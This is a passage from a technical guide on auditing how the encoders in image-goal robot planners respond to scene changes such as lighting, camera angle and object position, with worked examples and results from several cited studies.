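Setting γ to zero tests the live image alone, and setting δ to zero tests the goal photo alone. For the same displacement, the direction term has opposite signs in the two tests. While the mug is still on the counter, a change that lowers the goal distance when it affects only the live image may raise it when it affects only the goal photo.

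When the change affects both images, only the difference between δ and γ can change the goal distance. If dimming the lamp moved every embedding by the same vector, the two displacements would cancel and the goal distance would stay the same. In that case, the problem comes entirely from the difference in lighting between the photo and the scene, and retaking the photo in the scene's light would fix it.

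If the displacements don't cancel, a new photo may not be enough. In dim light the mug might blend into the wall, and moving it would then barely change the embedding. A test with the mug already in place would miss this, because the two images would be almost identical and the distance would be near zero in any light. The auditor should repeat the mug-position steps with both the live image and the photo taken in dim light, and compare the curve with the one from full light. If a 5 cm error raises the distance only a tenth as much as it does in full light, the distance gives the arm little guidance.

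### From goal distance to the planner's choice

The planner's choice depends on the gap between the candidates' costs. If a change shifts two predicted outcomes, a and b, by the same δ, the ‖δ‖² terms cancel and the gap changes by 2 δ · (a − b).

For example, take an embedding of three numbers with the goal at (0, 0, 0), outcome A at (2, 6, 0) and outcome B at (−3, 6, 0). The two outcomes differ only in the first number.

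| Scene | Shared displacement | Cost of A | Cost of B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | none | 40 | 45 | A |
| lamp dimmed | (0, 0, 10) | 140 | 145 | A |
| bowl added | (1, 0, 0) | 45 | 40 | B |

The lamp's displacement is ten times as long as the bowl's and more than triples both costs, but the planner still picks A. The bowl's displacement is small but reverses the choice because it lies along the line between the outcomes. Ranking the two changes by displacement would therefore give the wrong order for their effect on the planner's choice.

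By the same formula, a shared displacement must have length at least G / (2 ‖a − b‖) to close a gap G. Here that minimum is 5 / 10 = 0.5, so a measured displacement shorter than 0.5 can't reverse the choice, whatever its direction.

A change to the goal photo is always a shared displacement, because every candidate is compared with the same goal. If the photo's embedding moves by γ, the gap changes by exactly −2 γ · (a − b). A change to the live image may displace the candidates differently, because the world model predicts each outcome from the altered starting embedding, and the alteration may grow along one action sequence and fade along another. When A and B have different displacements, the ‖δ‖² terms no longer cancel, and even a displacement at right angles to a − b can alter the gap.

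The cancellation also requires squared Euclidean distance. V-JEPA 2-AC uses L1 distance, with which a shared displacement can reverse the choice even when it is perpendicular to a − b. For example, suppose the goal is at (0, 0), A is at (2, 0) and B is at (0, 2.5). Shifting both outcomes by (−5, −4) raises the squared distances from 4 and 6.25 to 25 and 27.25. The difference stays at 2.25, so a planner using squared distance would still choose A. The L1 distances rise from 2 and 2.5 to 7 and 6.5, so a planner using L1 would switch to B.

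For these reasons it is best to measure the effect on the planner's choice directly. The auditor can save one batch of action sequences from the unchanged scene (300 in the configuration Singh used) and score the same batch again after the change, so that randomness in the search doesn't affect the comparison. The auditor can then check whether the best sequence is still the best, and count how many of the 30 that the planner would have kept are still in the top 30.

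### LeWorldModel's response on Push-T

Bhosikar and colleagues measured the effects of single changes in detail for one of these planners, LeWorldModel. Their paper is mainly about how nearly invisible changes to an image can mislead the planner, but it first analyzes the embedding space on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position and angle. They took 4,000 recorded scenes, re-rendered each with only the agent's position, the block's position or the block's angle changed, and measured how far the embedding moved. Their ceiling is 19.7, the median distance between unrelated scenes.

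In an image 224 pixels wide, moving the block by one pixel displaced the embedding by 0.82 on average, while moving the agent by one pixel displaced it by 0.28. The block should have the larger effect, since the task is to place it. The planner minimises squared distance, so near the goal the difference is even larger, with a one-pixel error adding roughly 0.67 for the block and 0.08 for the agent. Because the agent's effect isn't zero, the planner will still partly optimise for matching the agent's final position to the goal image, even if an auditor's table marks that position as a nuisance factor.

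The response to moving the block levels off quickly. At 16 pixels the displacement was about 11.6, or 59% of the ceiling, and at 32 pixels it was about 17.3, or 88%. If each pixel had kept adding 0.82, the displacement at 32 pixels would have been 26. An auditor who tested only large moves would therefore underestimate the response per pixel to small moves, which matters most in the last part of the task. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a weak overall rank correlation (0.13) between embedding distance and task state for the same task. Bhosikar and colleagues use this saturation to explain that weak correlation too.

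Bhosikar and colleagues also ran a swap test on pairs of unrelated scenes. They moved one variable's value from one scene into the other and compared the resulting squared displacement with the squared distance between the two scenes.

| What they swapped | Share of the mean squared distance reproduced |
|---|---|
| block position and angle | 99% |
| block position only | 90% |
| block angle only | 61% |
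| agent position | 44% |

Each percentage measures how far a single swap moves the embedding from where it started, not a share of the total distance. The block's 99% therefore doesn't mean that everything else supplies 1%. The figures for the block and the agent add up to 143%, and those for the block's position and angle add up to 151%. Shares would add up to 100% only if the displacements added together and lay at right angles to one another.

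If the squared distance between scenes 1 and 2 is 100, giving scene 1 the block pose from scene 2 moves the embedding by a squared distance of 99. The mixed scene still has the wrong agent position, and if correcting it has its usual effect, the mixed scene is at a squared distance of about 44 from scene 2. So the block swap moves the embedding almost as far from scene 1 as scene 2 is, but not to the same place. Saturation partly explains why the swap moves the embedding so far. In random pairs, the blocks are typically about 50 pixels apart, which is enough to bring the distance near its ceiling even if the agent doesn't move.

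The effects of the two objects are easier to separate when the moves are small. Within a single scene, nudging the block and nudging the agent produce displacements that are nearly at right angles, with a median absolute cosine between 0.12 and 0.21. The squared length of their sum is therefore close to the sum of their squared lengths.

The direction of the response also changes as the block moves. Bhosikar and colleagues estimated the direction from a very small move and compared it with the actual displacement for larger moves. A cosine of 1 between the two would mean the direction had not changed.

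| Block moved by | Cosine with the direction of a tiny nudge |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 pixels | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| 8 pixels | 0.82 |
| 16 pixels | 0.65 |
| 32 pixels | 0.28 |

The cosine fell from 0.93 at 5° of rotation to 0.30 at 45°. It stayed near 0.88 when the agent moved by up to 16 pixels, so the agent's path through the embedding space is much straighter than the rotation path.

An auditor therefore can't measure one small nudge of the block and scale it up, but needs a separate image for each step. Multiplying each cosine by the length of the displacement gives the distance travelled along the original direction, which is roughly 7.5 at 16 pixels and only about 5 at 32. Tracking the block along that direction alone would suggest that it had moved part of the way back. Because the effect on the goal distance depends on direction, an auditor also can't infer the effect of a 30-pixel error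 from that of a 4-pixel error.

The turning also makes it unlikely that an engineer could fix the problem by strengthening or removing a single axis in the embedding for the block or the agent. Capturing 90% of the response to the block's position takes 52 of about 101 active dimensions. Those 52 also capture 60% of the response to the agent and 57% of the ordinary variation between scenes, so they are hardly specific to the block.

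These figures come from one trained model on one task with flat, plain graphics. Bhosikar and colleagues changed only the agent and the block in this analysis, so it doesn't cover lighting or added objects. The response might be more or less curved in DINO-WM, whose patch grid records positions more directly.

### Turning the camera: a test on reward models

A shift in the camera's angle is a natural candidate for a single-change test, since a tripod is easy to knock. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a well-documented example from a related kind of system, a reward model called DiTaR. DiTaR scores how well a robot's latest movement in a video fits the task, and a learning algorithm uses the scores to train the robot. DiTaR has no goal image, so its results don't measure goal distance.

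Li and colleagues altered videos of successful runs without changing the robot's actions, and recorded how much the reward changed. Turning the camera by 8° changed DiTaR's reward by 28.3% in one set of simulated tasks, while three other reward models changed by 41% to 55%. On real videos, DiTaR's reward changed by 4.3%, compared with 16% to 35% for the others. In a second simulator, they turned the view by 4°, 8°, 16°, 24° and 32°. The reward of ReWiND, a rival model, changed at least 3.8 times as much as DiTaR's at every angle.

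The stepped turns were synthetic and may have introduced artefacts, so Li and colleagues also rendered the same run from a second camera, a check worth copying. DiTaR's reward changed by 3.2% and ReWiND's by 18.5%, which agrees with the stepped test.

They also made changes that should affect the reward, such as cutting the videos into chunks and shuffling them. Without such a comparison, a reward model that gave every video the same score would look perfectly robust. DiTaR looks weaker on this comparison than its lead over the other models suggests. In the simulated tasks where an 8° camera turn changed its reward by 28.3%, shuffling the chunks lowered it by 28.9%, about the same amount. On real videos the figures were 4.3% and 7.0%.

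Li and colleagues altered whole videos, and DiTaR compares each moment with the moments just before it, so the closest equivalent in image-goal planning is the test that changes both the live image and the goal photo. A knocked tripod changes the camera angle in the live image but not in the goal photo. An auditor should expect a larger effect in that case, and should turn the camera in steps as small as 1° or 2° and plot the results alongside the mug's 5 cm error for comparison.

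## Measuring invariance and equivariance in self-supervised encoders

An audit of seven scene factors, with five steps each in 300 scenes, produces more than 10,000 displacements. That is too many to read through when comparing two encoders, so researchers condense them into a score. Every score leaves out some information, and an auditor needs to know whether the planner depends on that information.

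Most of the scores below come from studies of self-supervised encoders, which learn from images or video without human labels. DINOv2, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel's encoder are all of this type. The studies from 2020 to 2022 measured older networks, so their findings may not hold for the encoder in a current planner, but their methods are still usable.

### Cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance

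The simplest score compares the directions of two embeddings. If u is the embedding before the lamp dims and v the embedding after, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. A mean close to 1 over many scenes indicates invariance.

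Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, but most image-goal planners use a distance that depends on it. Suppose the goal embedding is (1, 0) and two outcomes have embeddings (3, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The first has a cosine similarity of 1 with the goal and the second 0.8, so the first is closer by that measure. But their squared distances from the goal are 4 and 0.4, so a planner using squared distance picks the second.

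The Mahalanobis distance takes length into account but rescales it. It divides the displacement in each direction by the usual spread of embeddings in that direction:

d(u, v) = √( (u − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (u − v) ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of embeddings from ordinary images. Suppose the embeddings have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, with no correlation. A lamp that moves the embedding by (5, 0) gives a distance of 0.5, and a bowl that moves it by (0, 1) gives 2. The bowl's effect is therefore more unusual for this encoder. The planner does no such rescaling, though, and in its distance the lamp's displacement is five times as long as the bowl's.

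*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) reports both measures for several encoders. The two measures sometimes ranked encoders differently. On photographs of textured surfaces taken from different angles, one encoder had a slightly better cosine similarity than another (0.72 against 0.70) but a slightly worse Mahalanobis distance (41.8 against 40.0).

Differences that small may also be due to chance. In the significance test Ericsson and Gouk used, two encoders' mean similarities over 1,000 images must differ by about 0.04 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The test assumes values between 0 and 1, but a difference between two similarities can be negative. Allowing for negative values raises the threshold to about 0.08.

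### Similarity within a scene and between scenes

If any two frames from that kitchen have a similarity of 0.985, a similarity of 0.99 after the lamp dims is weak evidence of invariance. An encoder that gave every image nearly the same embedding would do well on every "none" row of the table but be useless for planning. In Ericsson and Gouk's results, for example, a network with random weights had a mean similarity of 0.91 on real photographs of the same scenes with different amounts of blur, while a fully trained one had 0.90.

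The remedy is to compare the change with the ceiling, as in a single-change test. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, define invariance as

Inv = (b − d) / b,

where d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between an image and its changed version, and b is the cosine distance between two randomly chosen images. They also apply the change to one of the random images, because a strong change can alter how far apart embeddings lie in general. A score of 1 means full invariance. A score of 0 means that the change moves the embedding as far as swapping the scene for another.

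| Encoder | Similarity after dimming the lamp | Similarity of unrelated scenes | d | b | Inv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.975 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.985 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.33 |

In this made-up example, dimming the lamp moves B's embedding two-thirds as far as a change of scene does, even though B looks better if we compare only similarity.

A ratio can improve because the change has less effect or because unrelated scenes move further apart. In *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) compared ordinary networks with networks designed to handle rotation. Rotated copies of a handwritten digit had more similar embeddings in the purpose-built networks, but after normalisation the ordinary networks scored as more invariant, apparently because they spread unrelated digits more widely. That spread doesn't help an arm tell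 a dimmer lamp from a 5 cm error, so an auditor should report the effect of the change and the distance between unrelated scenes along with the ratio.

### Counting the units that respond

Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, score individual units, meaning single numbers in the embedding.

1. For each unit, set a threshold so that it "fires" on a fixed share G of all images. With ten kinds of object, G is 1/10. (A unit may also fire on low values instead of high ones.)
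2. For each kind of object, collect images in which one factor varies, such as the direction of the light. Record the share L on which the unit fires.
3. Divide L by G.
4. Average this ratio over the 10 or 25 best units and all kinds of object, and express it as a percentage of the highest possible value.

If a unit fires on 18 of 20 photos of mugs under different lights, L is 0.9 and the ratio is 9. The maximum is 10, so the unit scores 90%. A unit can't get a high score by firing on everything, because the threshold limits it to a tenth of all images.

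The drawback for an audit is that the score covers only the best units, while a planner's distance would add up the differences in all of the roughly 2,000 numbers that the networks in this study produce per image. The score also depends on how many units are chosen. For the direction of light, the score of MoCo v2, a self-supervised method, fell from 90% with 10 units to 81% with 25. Because the score uses a threshold, a response just above it counts the same as one far above it.

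These are the 2020 results with 25 units. "Supervised" means a network trained on labelled photos, and PIRL is a second self-supervised method.

| What varied | Supervised | MoCo v2 | PIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| how much of the object was hidden | 74.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% |
| viewpoint | 82.6% | 75.1% | 76.1% |
| direction of the light | 89.1% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| colour of the light | 99.4% | 97.1% | 97.2% |

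The self-supervised networks did better only on hidden objects. Purushwalkam and Gupta attribute this to their training, which matches different crops of the same photo.

### Deviation under a group of transformations

Some image changes form a group in the mathematical sense: each can be undone, and doing two in a row gives another change in the set. Rotations by multiples of 45° are an example. For these, Kvinge and colleagues measure how far an encoder deviates from exact invariance:

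deviation = (1/M) × the mean of ‖E(gx) − Ē(x)‖ over all images x and transformations g.

Here gx is the transformed image, Ē(x) is the average embedding of all transformed versions of x, and M is the average distance between embeddings of different images. Suppose the four quarter turns of an overhead photo have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and each is a distance of 1 from it. If M is 5, the deviation is 0.2. Multiplying every embedding by 10 also multiplies M by 10, so the deviation stays at 0.2. Without dividing by M, it would rise from 1 to 10 even though the relative distances between embeddings are the same.

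An equivariance test compares the embedding of the transformed image with the transformed embedding of the original. It suits patch grids, where the expected result is easy to state. Suppose a row of four patches has the values 0, 0, 5, 0, and the image shifts one patch to the right. An equivariant encoder would give 0, 0, 0, 5. If the actual values are 0, 0, 1, 4, their Euclidean distance is only 1.4 from the prediction but 5.7 from the original row, so the encoder responds strongly to the shift and nearly as predicted. Kvinge and colleagues use cosine similarity for this comparison.

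The score is an average, so good results at seven angles can hide a poor result at an eighth. The worst result therefore belongs in the report too. Rotating a square photo leaves empty corners, so Kvinge and colleagues put a circular mask over every image to avoid measuring the encoder's response to the corners.

The method doesn't cover changes of background, because no known group describes them. It also can't measure equivariance to colour, because nobody knows how the numbers inside the network should change when the colour does. It therefore can't be used for most of the mug table, and the score is mainly useful for camera shifts, rotations and mirror images.

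The result can also depend on which layer one measures. Networks with random weights gave nearly the same classification for every rotation of an image, but their embeddings were much less invariant than those of trained networks. Kvinge and colleagues suspect that the outputs were stable because an untrained network hardly responds to its input. An auditor should measure only the embedding that enters the goal distance.

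### Whether displacements point the same way

An encoder can respond strongly to a change and still be predictable if it responds similarly in every scene. Bouchacourt and colleagues test this by measuring how the change displaces each scene's embedding, then averaging the cosine similarity between displacements over pairs of scenes. Suppose dimming the lamp displaces the embeddings of three kitchens by (3, 4), (4, 3) and (4, −3). The pairwise cosine similarities are 0.96, 0 and 0.28, which average 0.41.

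They then compare this average with a baseline computed after shuffling the values in each embedding dimension among the scenes. (Their appendix gives the score as baseline minus measured value, which contradicts its statement that higher scores mean more equivariance.) This baseline can badly understate equivariance. If dimming the lamp moved every embedding by exactly the same vector, shuffling would change nothing and the score would be zero, even though the response would be perfectly predictable.

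*PUG* uses the plain cosine, which avoids this problem. Its animals are rendered, so a penguin and a cat can undergo exactly the same change of background. In 2023, the average alignment across nine vision-language models, which learn from captioned images, was 0.78 for background, 0.15 for the animal's texture and 0.06 for its size.

High alignment matters because a displacement shared by the live image and the goal photo cancels out of the goal distance. A cosine of 0.78 gives only partial cancellation, since the difference between two displacements of equal length is still 66% as long as either one. The displacements would probably align better for two images of the same kitchen than for images of a penguin and a cat, but an auditor would have to check.

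Low alignment is harder to interpret. The cosine ignores length, so 0.06 could come from large responses in unrelated directions or from responses too small to matter. A response may also follow a rule that depends on the starting position. When Bhosikar and colleagues moved the block in Push-T, the direction of the displacement turned steadily as the block went further. Under this score, that steady turn would look like a lack of equivariance.

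### Where invariances come from

Many self-supervised encoders learn from augmentation, the automatic alteration of training images. In contrastive training, the network learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same photo and dissimilar embeddings to different photos. The choice of alterations therefore determines some of the encoder's invariances.

Ericsson and Gouk trained three copies of one network with MoCo v2. They trained one on only crops and mirror images, another on only colour changes and blur, and the third on both. They then measured the cosine similarity between each copy's representations of real photographs of the same object or scene.

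| Real change | Crops and mirroring | Colour and blur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| viewpoint | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| colour of the light | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| exposure | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| position of a spotlight | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

Training on colour changes helped with the colour of the light and with exposure, both of which alter the whole picture in much the same way. It didn't help with the spotlight. The room was dim in those photographs, so moving the spotlight left different parts of the object dark, which resembles cropping more than a colour change.

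Dimming a kitchen lamp darkens the picture, but it also weakens the lamp's shadows, removes highlights from the mug and leaves the daylight from the window unchanged. Synthetic brightness shifts reproduce only the darkening, so an encoder's invariance to them is weak evidence for the lamp row of the table.

Invariance can also make it harder to recover positions from an embedding. When a simple model had to locate points on a face from the embedding, it explained 68% of the variation with the colour-and-blur encoder and 17% with the crop-and-mirror encoder. A planner that has to place a mug needs this kind of positional information. Purushwalkam and Gupta point out that two crops of an indoor photo may show different objects, such as a chair and a table, and training then pushes their embeddings together. They argue that the method works well mostly because the usual training photos show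 one central object. On photos of a cluttered kitchen, the same training might give a mug and a bowl similar embeddings.

A list of augmentations is a good but incomplete guide to what to test, because networks also become invariant to changes that no augmentation targets. Bouchacourt and colleagues studied networks trained on labelled photos and found that the photos were the main source of invariance. Crops and mirroring raised invariance to shifts only slightly, and training made the networks more invariant to changes of appearance even where no augmentation targeted them. The training method seems to explain much of the difference from Ericsson and Gouk's results, because a contrastive method directly rewards matching embeddings. Kvinge and colleagues found that a contrastive network was clearly more invariant to mirroring than an early DINO network and two supervised ones.

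Large, general encoders may also handle lighting changes poorly. In the *PUG* tests of 2023, all eleven image classifiers had their lowest accuracy on renders with altered light. The one based on DINOv2 recognised 84.5% of ordinary test photos but 6.1% of these renders. Accuracy is an indirect measure, since any encoder would do worse on objects too dark to see, but these results still make the lamp row a priority.

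### PhyLatent's paired tests

Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of encoder that planners use. In *PhyLatent*, they measured LeWorldModel and their own retrained version of it, also called PhyLatent, on four simulated tasks. Each comparison uses an anchor image, a near image whose physical state is similar, and a far image whose state differs more. The tests check whether the embedding places the near image closer to the anchor than it places the far image. In the kitchen, the mug might be in place in the anchor image, 5 cm off in the near image and 30 cm off in the far image.

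The appearance test uses only triples (an anchor, a near image and a far image) that the encoder orders correctly. All three images are given the same change in brightness or tint, or the same faint checkerboard pattern, and the encoder fails if the far image is no longer further from the anchor than the near one. The physical test uses unaltered images, with the near image from the closest quarter of a reference set and the far image from the most distant quarter. An encoder that ordered them at random would fail half the time.

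| Task | Appearance failures, LeWorldModel → PhyLatent | Physical failures | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (arm moves a block) | 19.6% → 11.0% | 45.5% → 32.8% | 69.7% → 81.7% |
| TwoRooms (navigation) | 17.2% → 4.7% | 47.7% → 26.7% | 83.2% → 96.8% |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 18.6% → 7.7% | 47.6% → 33.5% | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Push-T | 9.9% → 3.4% | 38.4% → 30.7% | 84.5% → 85.5% |

On three of the tasks, LeWorldModel did little better than chance on the physical test, yet its planner usually succeeded. One possible reason is that the test scales every embedding to length 1, while the planner uses unscaled squared distances. Another is that the reference images come from the whole dataset, so even a "near" image may lie beyond the point of saturation, while in the last part of a task the planner must rank much closer states correctly.

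Lower failure rates didn't reliably improve control either. On Reacher, failure rates fell sharply but the success rate stayed the same. When Zeng and colleagues removed one training component from PhyLatent, physical failures on Cube fell from 32.8% to 28.9%, but the success rate also fell, from 81.7% to 79.3%, a difference small enough to be noise. Removing the component meant to produce invariance lowered appearance failures from 11.0% to 9.7%.

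The appearance test also covers a narrow range of changes. All three images receive the same change, as if the lamp were dimmed for both the goal photo and the live scene, so the test doesn't cover a bright goal photo and a dim kitchen. The brightness change is also mild. At its strongest, it lowers a white pixel to 87% of full brightness and raises a black one to 11%, which makes the picture look more washed out than dark. An auditor who reuses the test should add stronger changes, apply them to one image at a time, and use the planner's own distance measure.

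Zeng and colleagues did use the planner's distance when they replayed individual failures, and their method is well worth copying. In one run on Cube, the chosen plan left the block 10 cm from its target, while another candidate would have brought it within 1.5 cm. They executed both plans in the simulator and encoded the actual outcomes. The goal distance was 207 for the bad outcome and 345 for the good one, so the encoder had the order wrong. In a second run, the encoder had the order right, with distances of 227 for the bad plan and 81 for the good one. But the world model had predicted distances of 2.9 for the bad plan and 55 for the good one, so the error was in the prediction.

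A third paired test counts such prediction faults. The simulator tries seven actions from the same state, and the test records a failure when the encoder orders the real outcomes correctly but the world model reverses that order. On Cube, the failure rate fell from 14.5% with LeWorldModel to 7.7% with PhyLatent.

### PoseBench's tests of object orientation

The tipped mug case depends on how well an encoder distinguishes orientations. Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested this in *PoseBench* with 31 encoders, including DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. They rendered each of 125 objects from 162 known views. Given a new image of an object, they ranked its 162 views by how well each view's patches matched the new image's. If the encoder captures orientation, the views closest to the true orientation should rank first.

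Their main score, nDCG, compares the top of this ranking with the ideal order. It gives partial credit for near misses and reaches 1 for a perfect ranking. With rendered images as queries, the average over the top five was 0.91, and only 8% of those five views were more than 90° off. With real photographs, the score fell to 0.63 and the share of views more than 90° off rose to 44%. The drop combines the effects of lighting, occlusion and the camera. With scores smoothed across neighbouring views, the final layer of the DINOv2 models scored 0.93 on renders and 0.74 on photographs. An audit that used only renders could therefore greatly overstate how well an encoder recognises a tipped mug.

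Model size did not predict quality well. The smallest DINOv3 model, with 21 million parameters, had the highest score on photographs, 0.777. The largest DINOv2 model, with 1.1 billion, scored 0.771, a difference too small to rank the two. The choice of layer mattered more than size. For 22 of the 31 encoders, a layer slightly before the middle scored highest on renders, while later layers did better on photographs. An auditor should test the layer that the planner uses, since a good result from another layer may not carry over.

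Yeasmin and colleagues also grouped the photographs by how much of the object was visible. The scores of DeiT III, a supervised network, hardly fell as more of the object was hidden, but they had little room to fall because they were only 0.53 to 0.57 even on fully visible objects. Among the other networks, DINOv2's scores fell least.

These results don't directly predict goal distances. PoseBench removes the background, ignores the summary vector, and matches each patch to the most similar one anywhere on the object, whereas DINO-WM's distance compares patches at the same position in the image. A good PoseBench score means the patches contain information about orientation, but the auditor still has to tip the mug and see whether the goal distance rises by at least R.

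### Background in DINO features

PoseBench masks the background, so it can't show how much DINOv2's features depend on it. Papers disagree about this, and the answer matters for any planner built on DINOv2. In *GIRL*, a paper on training simulated robots, Hiremath (2026) argues that DINOv2's summary vector changes little when the background changes but a lot when the robot's posture does. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso and colleagues found that the first principal component of DINOv2's patch features, the direction in which they vary most, mostly encodes background and layout.

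The two papers measured different things. Hiremath's claim is about how far a single vector for the whole image moves when one factor changes, while Toso and colleagues' finding is about what accounts for most of the variation among the patch vectors. Both can be true because a mug covers only a few patches, so background could dominate the patch features even if the whole-image vector depended mostly on the mug.

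Neither result shows how the goal distance responds. Hiremath supports the claim with an argument about which patches DINOv2's attention favours and with performance results. The system's lead over DreamerV3, which doesn't use DINOv2, grew from 0.10 to 0.22 on a normalised score when each episode had a randomly chosen video frame as its background. That is consistent with a stable summary vector, but the system passes the vector through a layer trained for the task, and that layer may have removed the background. A principal component that encodes background adds to the goal distance only if the background differs between the live image and the goal photo.

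DINO-WM plans with patch features, so a new background could still affect its planning even if the summary vector stayed stable. Switching to the summary vector isn't an easy fix, because it made success on Push-T much lower in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

A small experiment could resolve the question for a particular planner. The auditor changes only the background, then only the robot's posture or the mug's position, and measures how far each change moves the summary vector and the patch grid. Dividing each displacement by the ceiling for its type of embedding makes the four results comparable. If the background change moves the summary vector less than the other change does, but moves the patches more, both papers are right. The posture of a real person needs separate tests because Hiremath's evidence comes from simulated bodies.

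## Comparing what probes can read with what the distance counts

When the goal distance hardly responds to the mug's position, auditors usually use a probe to check whether the encoder captured that position. A probe is a small model trained to read a scene factor out of a frozen embedding. If it can predict the mug's position, the embedding contains that information, but the information may still have little effect on the goal distance. In several planners, a probe recovers positions almost perfectly from embeddings whose distances barely reflect how far apart those positions are.

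### Training a probe

1. Collect images in which the factor varies, along with its true value in each. For the mug, these could be 2,000 renders with the mug in random places. The lamp, the bowl and the kitchen should vary too, or the probe may rely on something that won't hold later.
2. Encode the images with the planner's encoder and leave its weights alone.
3. Divide the images into a training part and a test part by scene. If photos of the same kitchen end up in both parts, the probe can score well by recognising the kitchen.
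4. Fit the probe on the training part and score it on the test part.

Most of the studies below use ridge regression. It predicts the factor y as a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, w · z + b, and picks the weights that minimise

Σ (y − w · z − b)² + α‖w‖².

The second term penalises large weights, and α sets how strongly. The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the summed squared prediction errors to the summed squared deviations from the average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. An R² of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 1 cm if the mug's positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but to 10 cm if the standard deviation is 1 m, which is too large an error for a task with a 5 cm tolerance. The auditor should therefore also report the error in centimetres.

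Held-out scenes matter most for large embeddings. DINO-WM produces 75,264 numbers per image, so a linear probe trained on 2,000 images could fit almost any set of labels, including random ones.

### An untrained network as the baseline

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how much of a probe's success comes from the encoder's training. They drew 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, one underwater and one a Western. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probe had to recover their 12 position coordinates from DINOv3's 768-number summary vector. They repeated the test with an untrained version of the same network, which had random weights.

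| DINOv3 network | R² with a fixed penalty | R² with a tuned penalty |
|---|---|---|
| trained | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| untrained | 0.33 | 0.66 |

An untrained network can reach an R² of 0.66 because it computes hundreds of random combinations of the pixels, and a weighted sum of enough such combinations can approximate almost any smooth property of the scene. Training accounts only for the increase from 0.66 to 0.91.

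With a fixed penalty, training appears to add about twice as much. The untrained network's features have 14 to 29 times less variance, so its probe needs larger weights, which the penalty shrinks. With n training scenes, a penalty of α multiplies the fitted weight on a single coordinate with variance λ by nλ / (nλ + α). With 5,000 scenes and α = 1, it halves the weight on a coordinate with variance 0.0002 but hardly changes the weight on one with variance 0.04. The auditor should tune the penalty separately for each network, using only the training scenes.

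A second baseline uses no network. Kutluozen and colleagues shrank the cartoons to 32 × 32 pixels, fitted the probe to the raw pixels, and got an R² of 0.995, higher than for any encoder they tested. Positions in simple, clean renders are easy to read from almost any representation. The trained network's advantage over the untrained one was largest for the animals, which are small. With the fixed penalty, the trained network scored 0.87 on them and the untrained one 0.17. A mug in a kitchen is also small, so a probe for its position is a more demanding test than a probe for the position of the robot's arm.

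The probes were less accurate when the style changed. With averaged patch features, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 when the probe was trained and tested on the same style, but 0.65 when it was trained on the other style. An auditor can run the same check by training a probe on daylight images and testing it on images taken under the lamp.

### Metric leverage

A probe is free to give any number in the embedding as much weight as it likes, but the planner's distance gives every number the same weight. Hu and colleagues work out the consequences in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, the paper that introduced SCALE. They define the metric leverage of a direction in the embedding space as the average amount it contributes to the squared distance between two randomly chosen scenes. If the two scenes have coordinates c and c′ along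 that direction, and the coordinate has variance λ, the metric leverage is

E[(c − c′)²] = λ + λ = 2λ,

because the variance of a difference between two independent values is the sum of their variances.

An embedding could have only two directions, one that holds the mug's position, with variance 0.04, and one that holds the lighting, with variance 4.

| Direction | Variance | Metric leverage | Share of the average squared distance |
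|---|---|---|---|
| mug position | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1% |
| lighting | 4 | 8 | 99% |

Suppose the mug's positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so a probe that multiplies it by 50 recovers the position in centimetres exactly, with an R² of 1. A 5 cm error in the mug's position changes this coordinate by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the planner's distance. R, the unit for the tolerances in the mug table, is therefore 0.01. A lighting change of a tenth of a standard deviation moves the other coordinate by 0.2, which adds 0.04, or 4 R. The table's limit for the lamp is 0.3 R, so this encoder fails even though the probe reads the mug's position perfectly.

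Hu and colleagues prove that this can happen however small a correlation one asks for. As long as the embedding has more dimensions than the task has state variables, there is an encoder from which a linear probe recovers every variable exactly, while the correlation between squared embedding distances and squared state differences is as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such an encoder. It stores the d_q state variables, each with variance 1, in d_q directions scaled down by a factor α (here a scale, not the ridge penalty), and fills the other d_z − d_q directions with unrelated values of variance 1. The correlation is then

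1 / √(1 + (d_z − d_q) / (α⁴ d_q)),

which falls towards zero as α shrinks. The mug example corresponds to one direction of each kind and α = 0.1, and its correlation is about 0.01.

The correlation can be low even if no direction is especially weak. LeWorldModel's training pushes its embeddings towards equal variance in all 192 directions. If six of these directions held the six state variables of Push-T and the others were unrelated to them, α would be 1 and the six would account for about 3% of the average squared distance. The formula would then give a correlation of 0.18.

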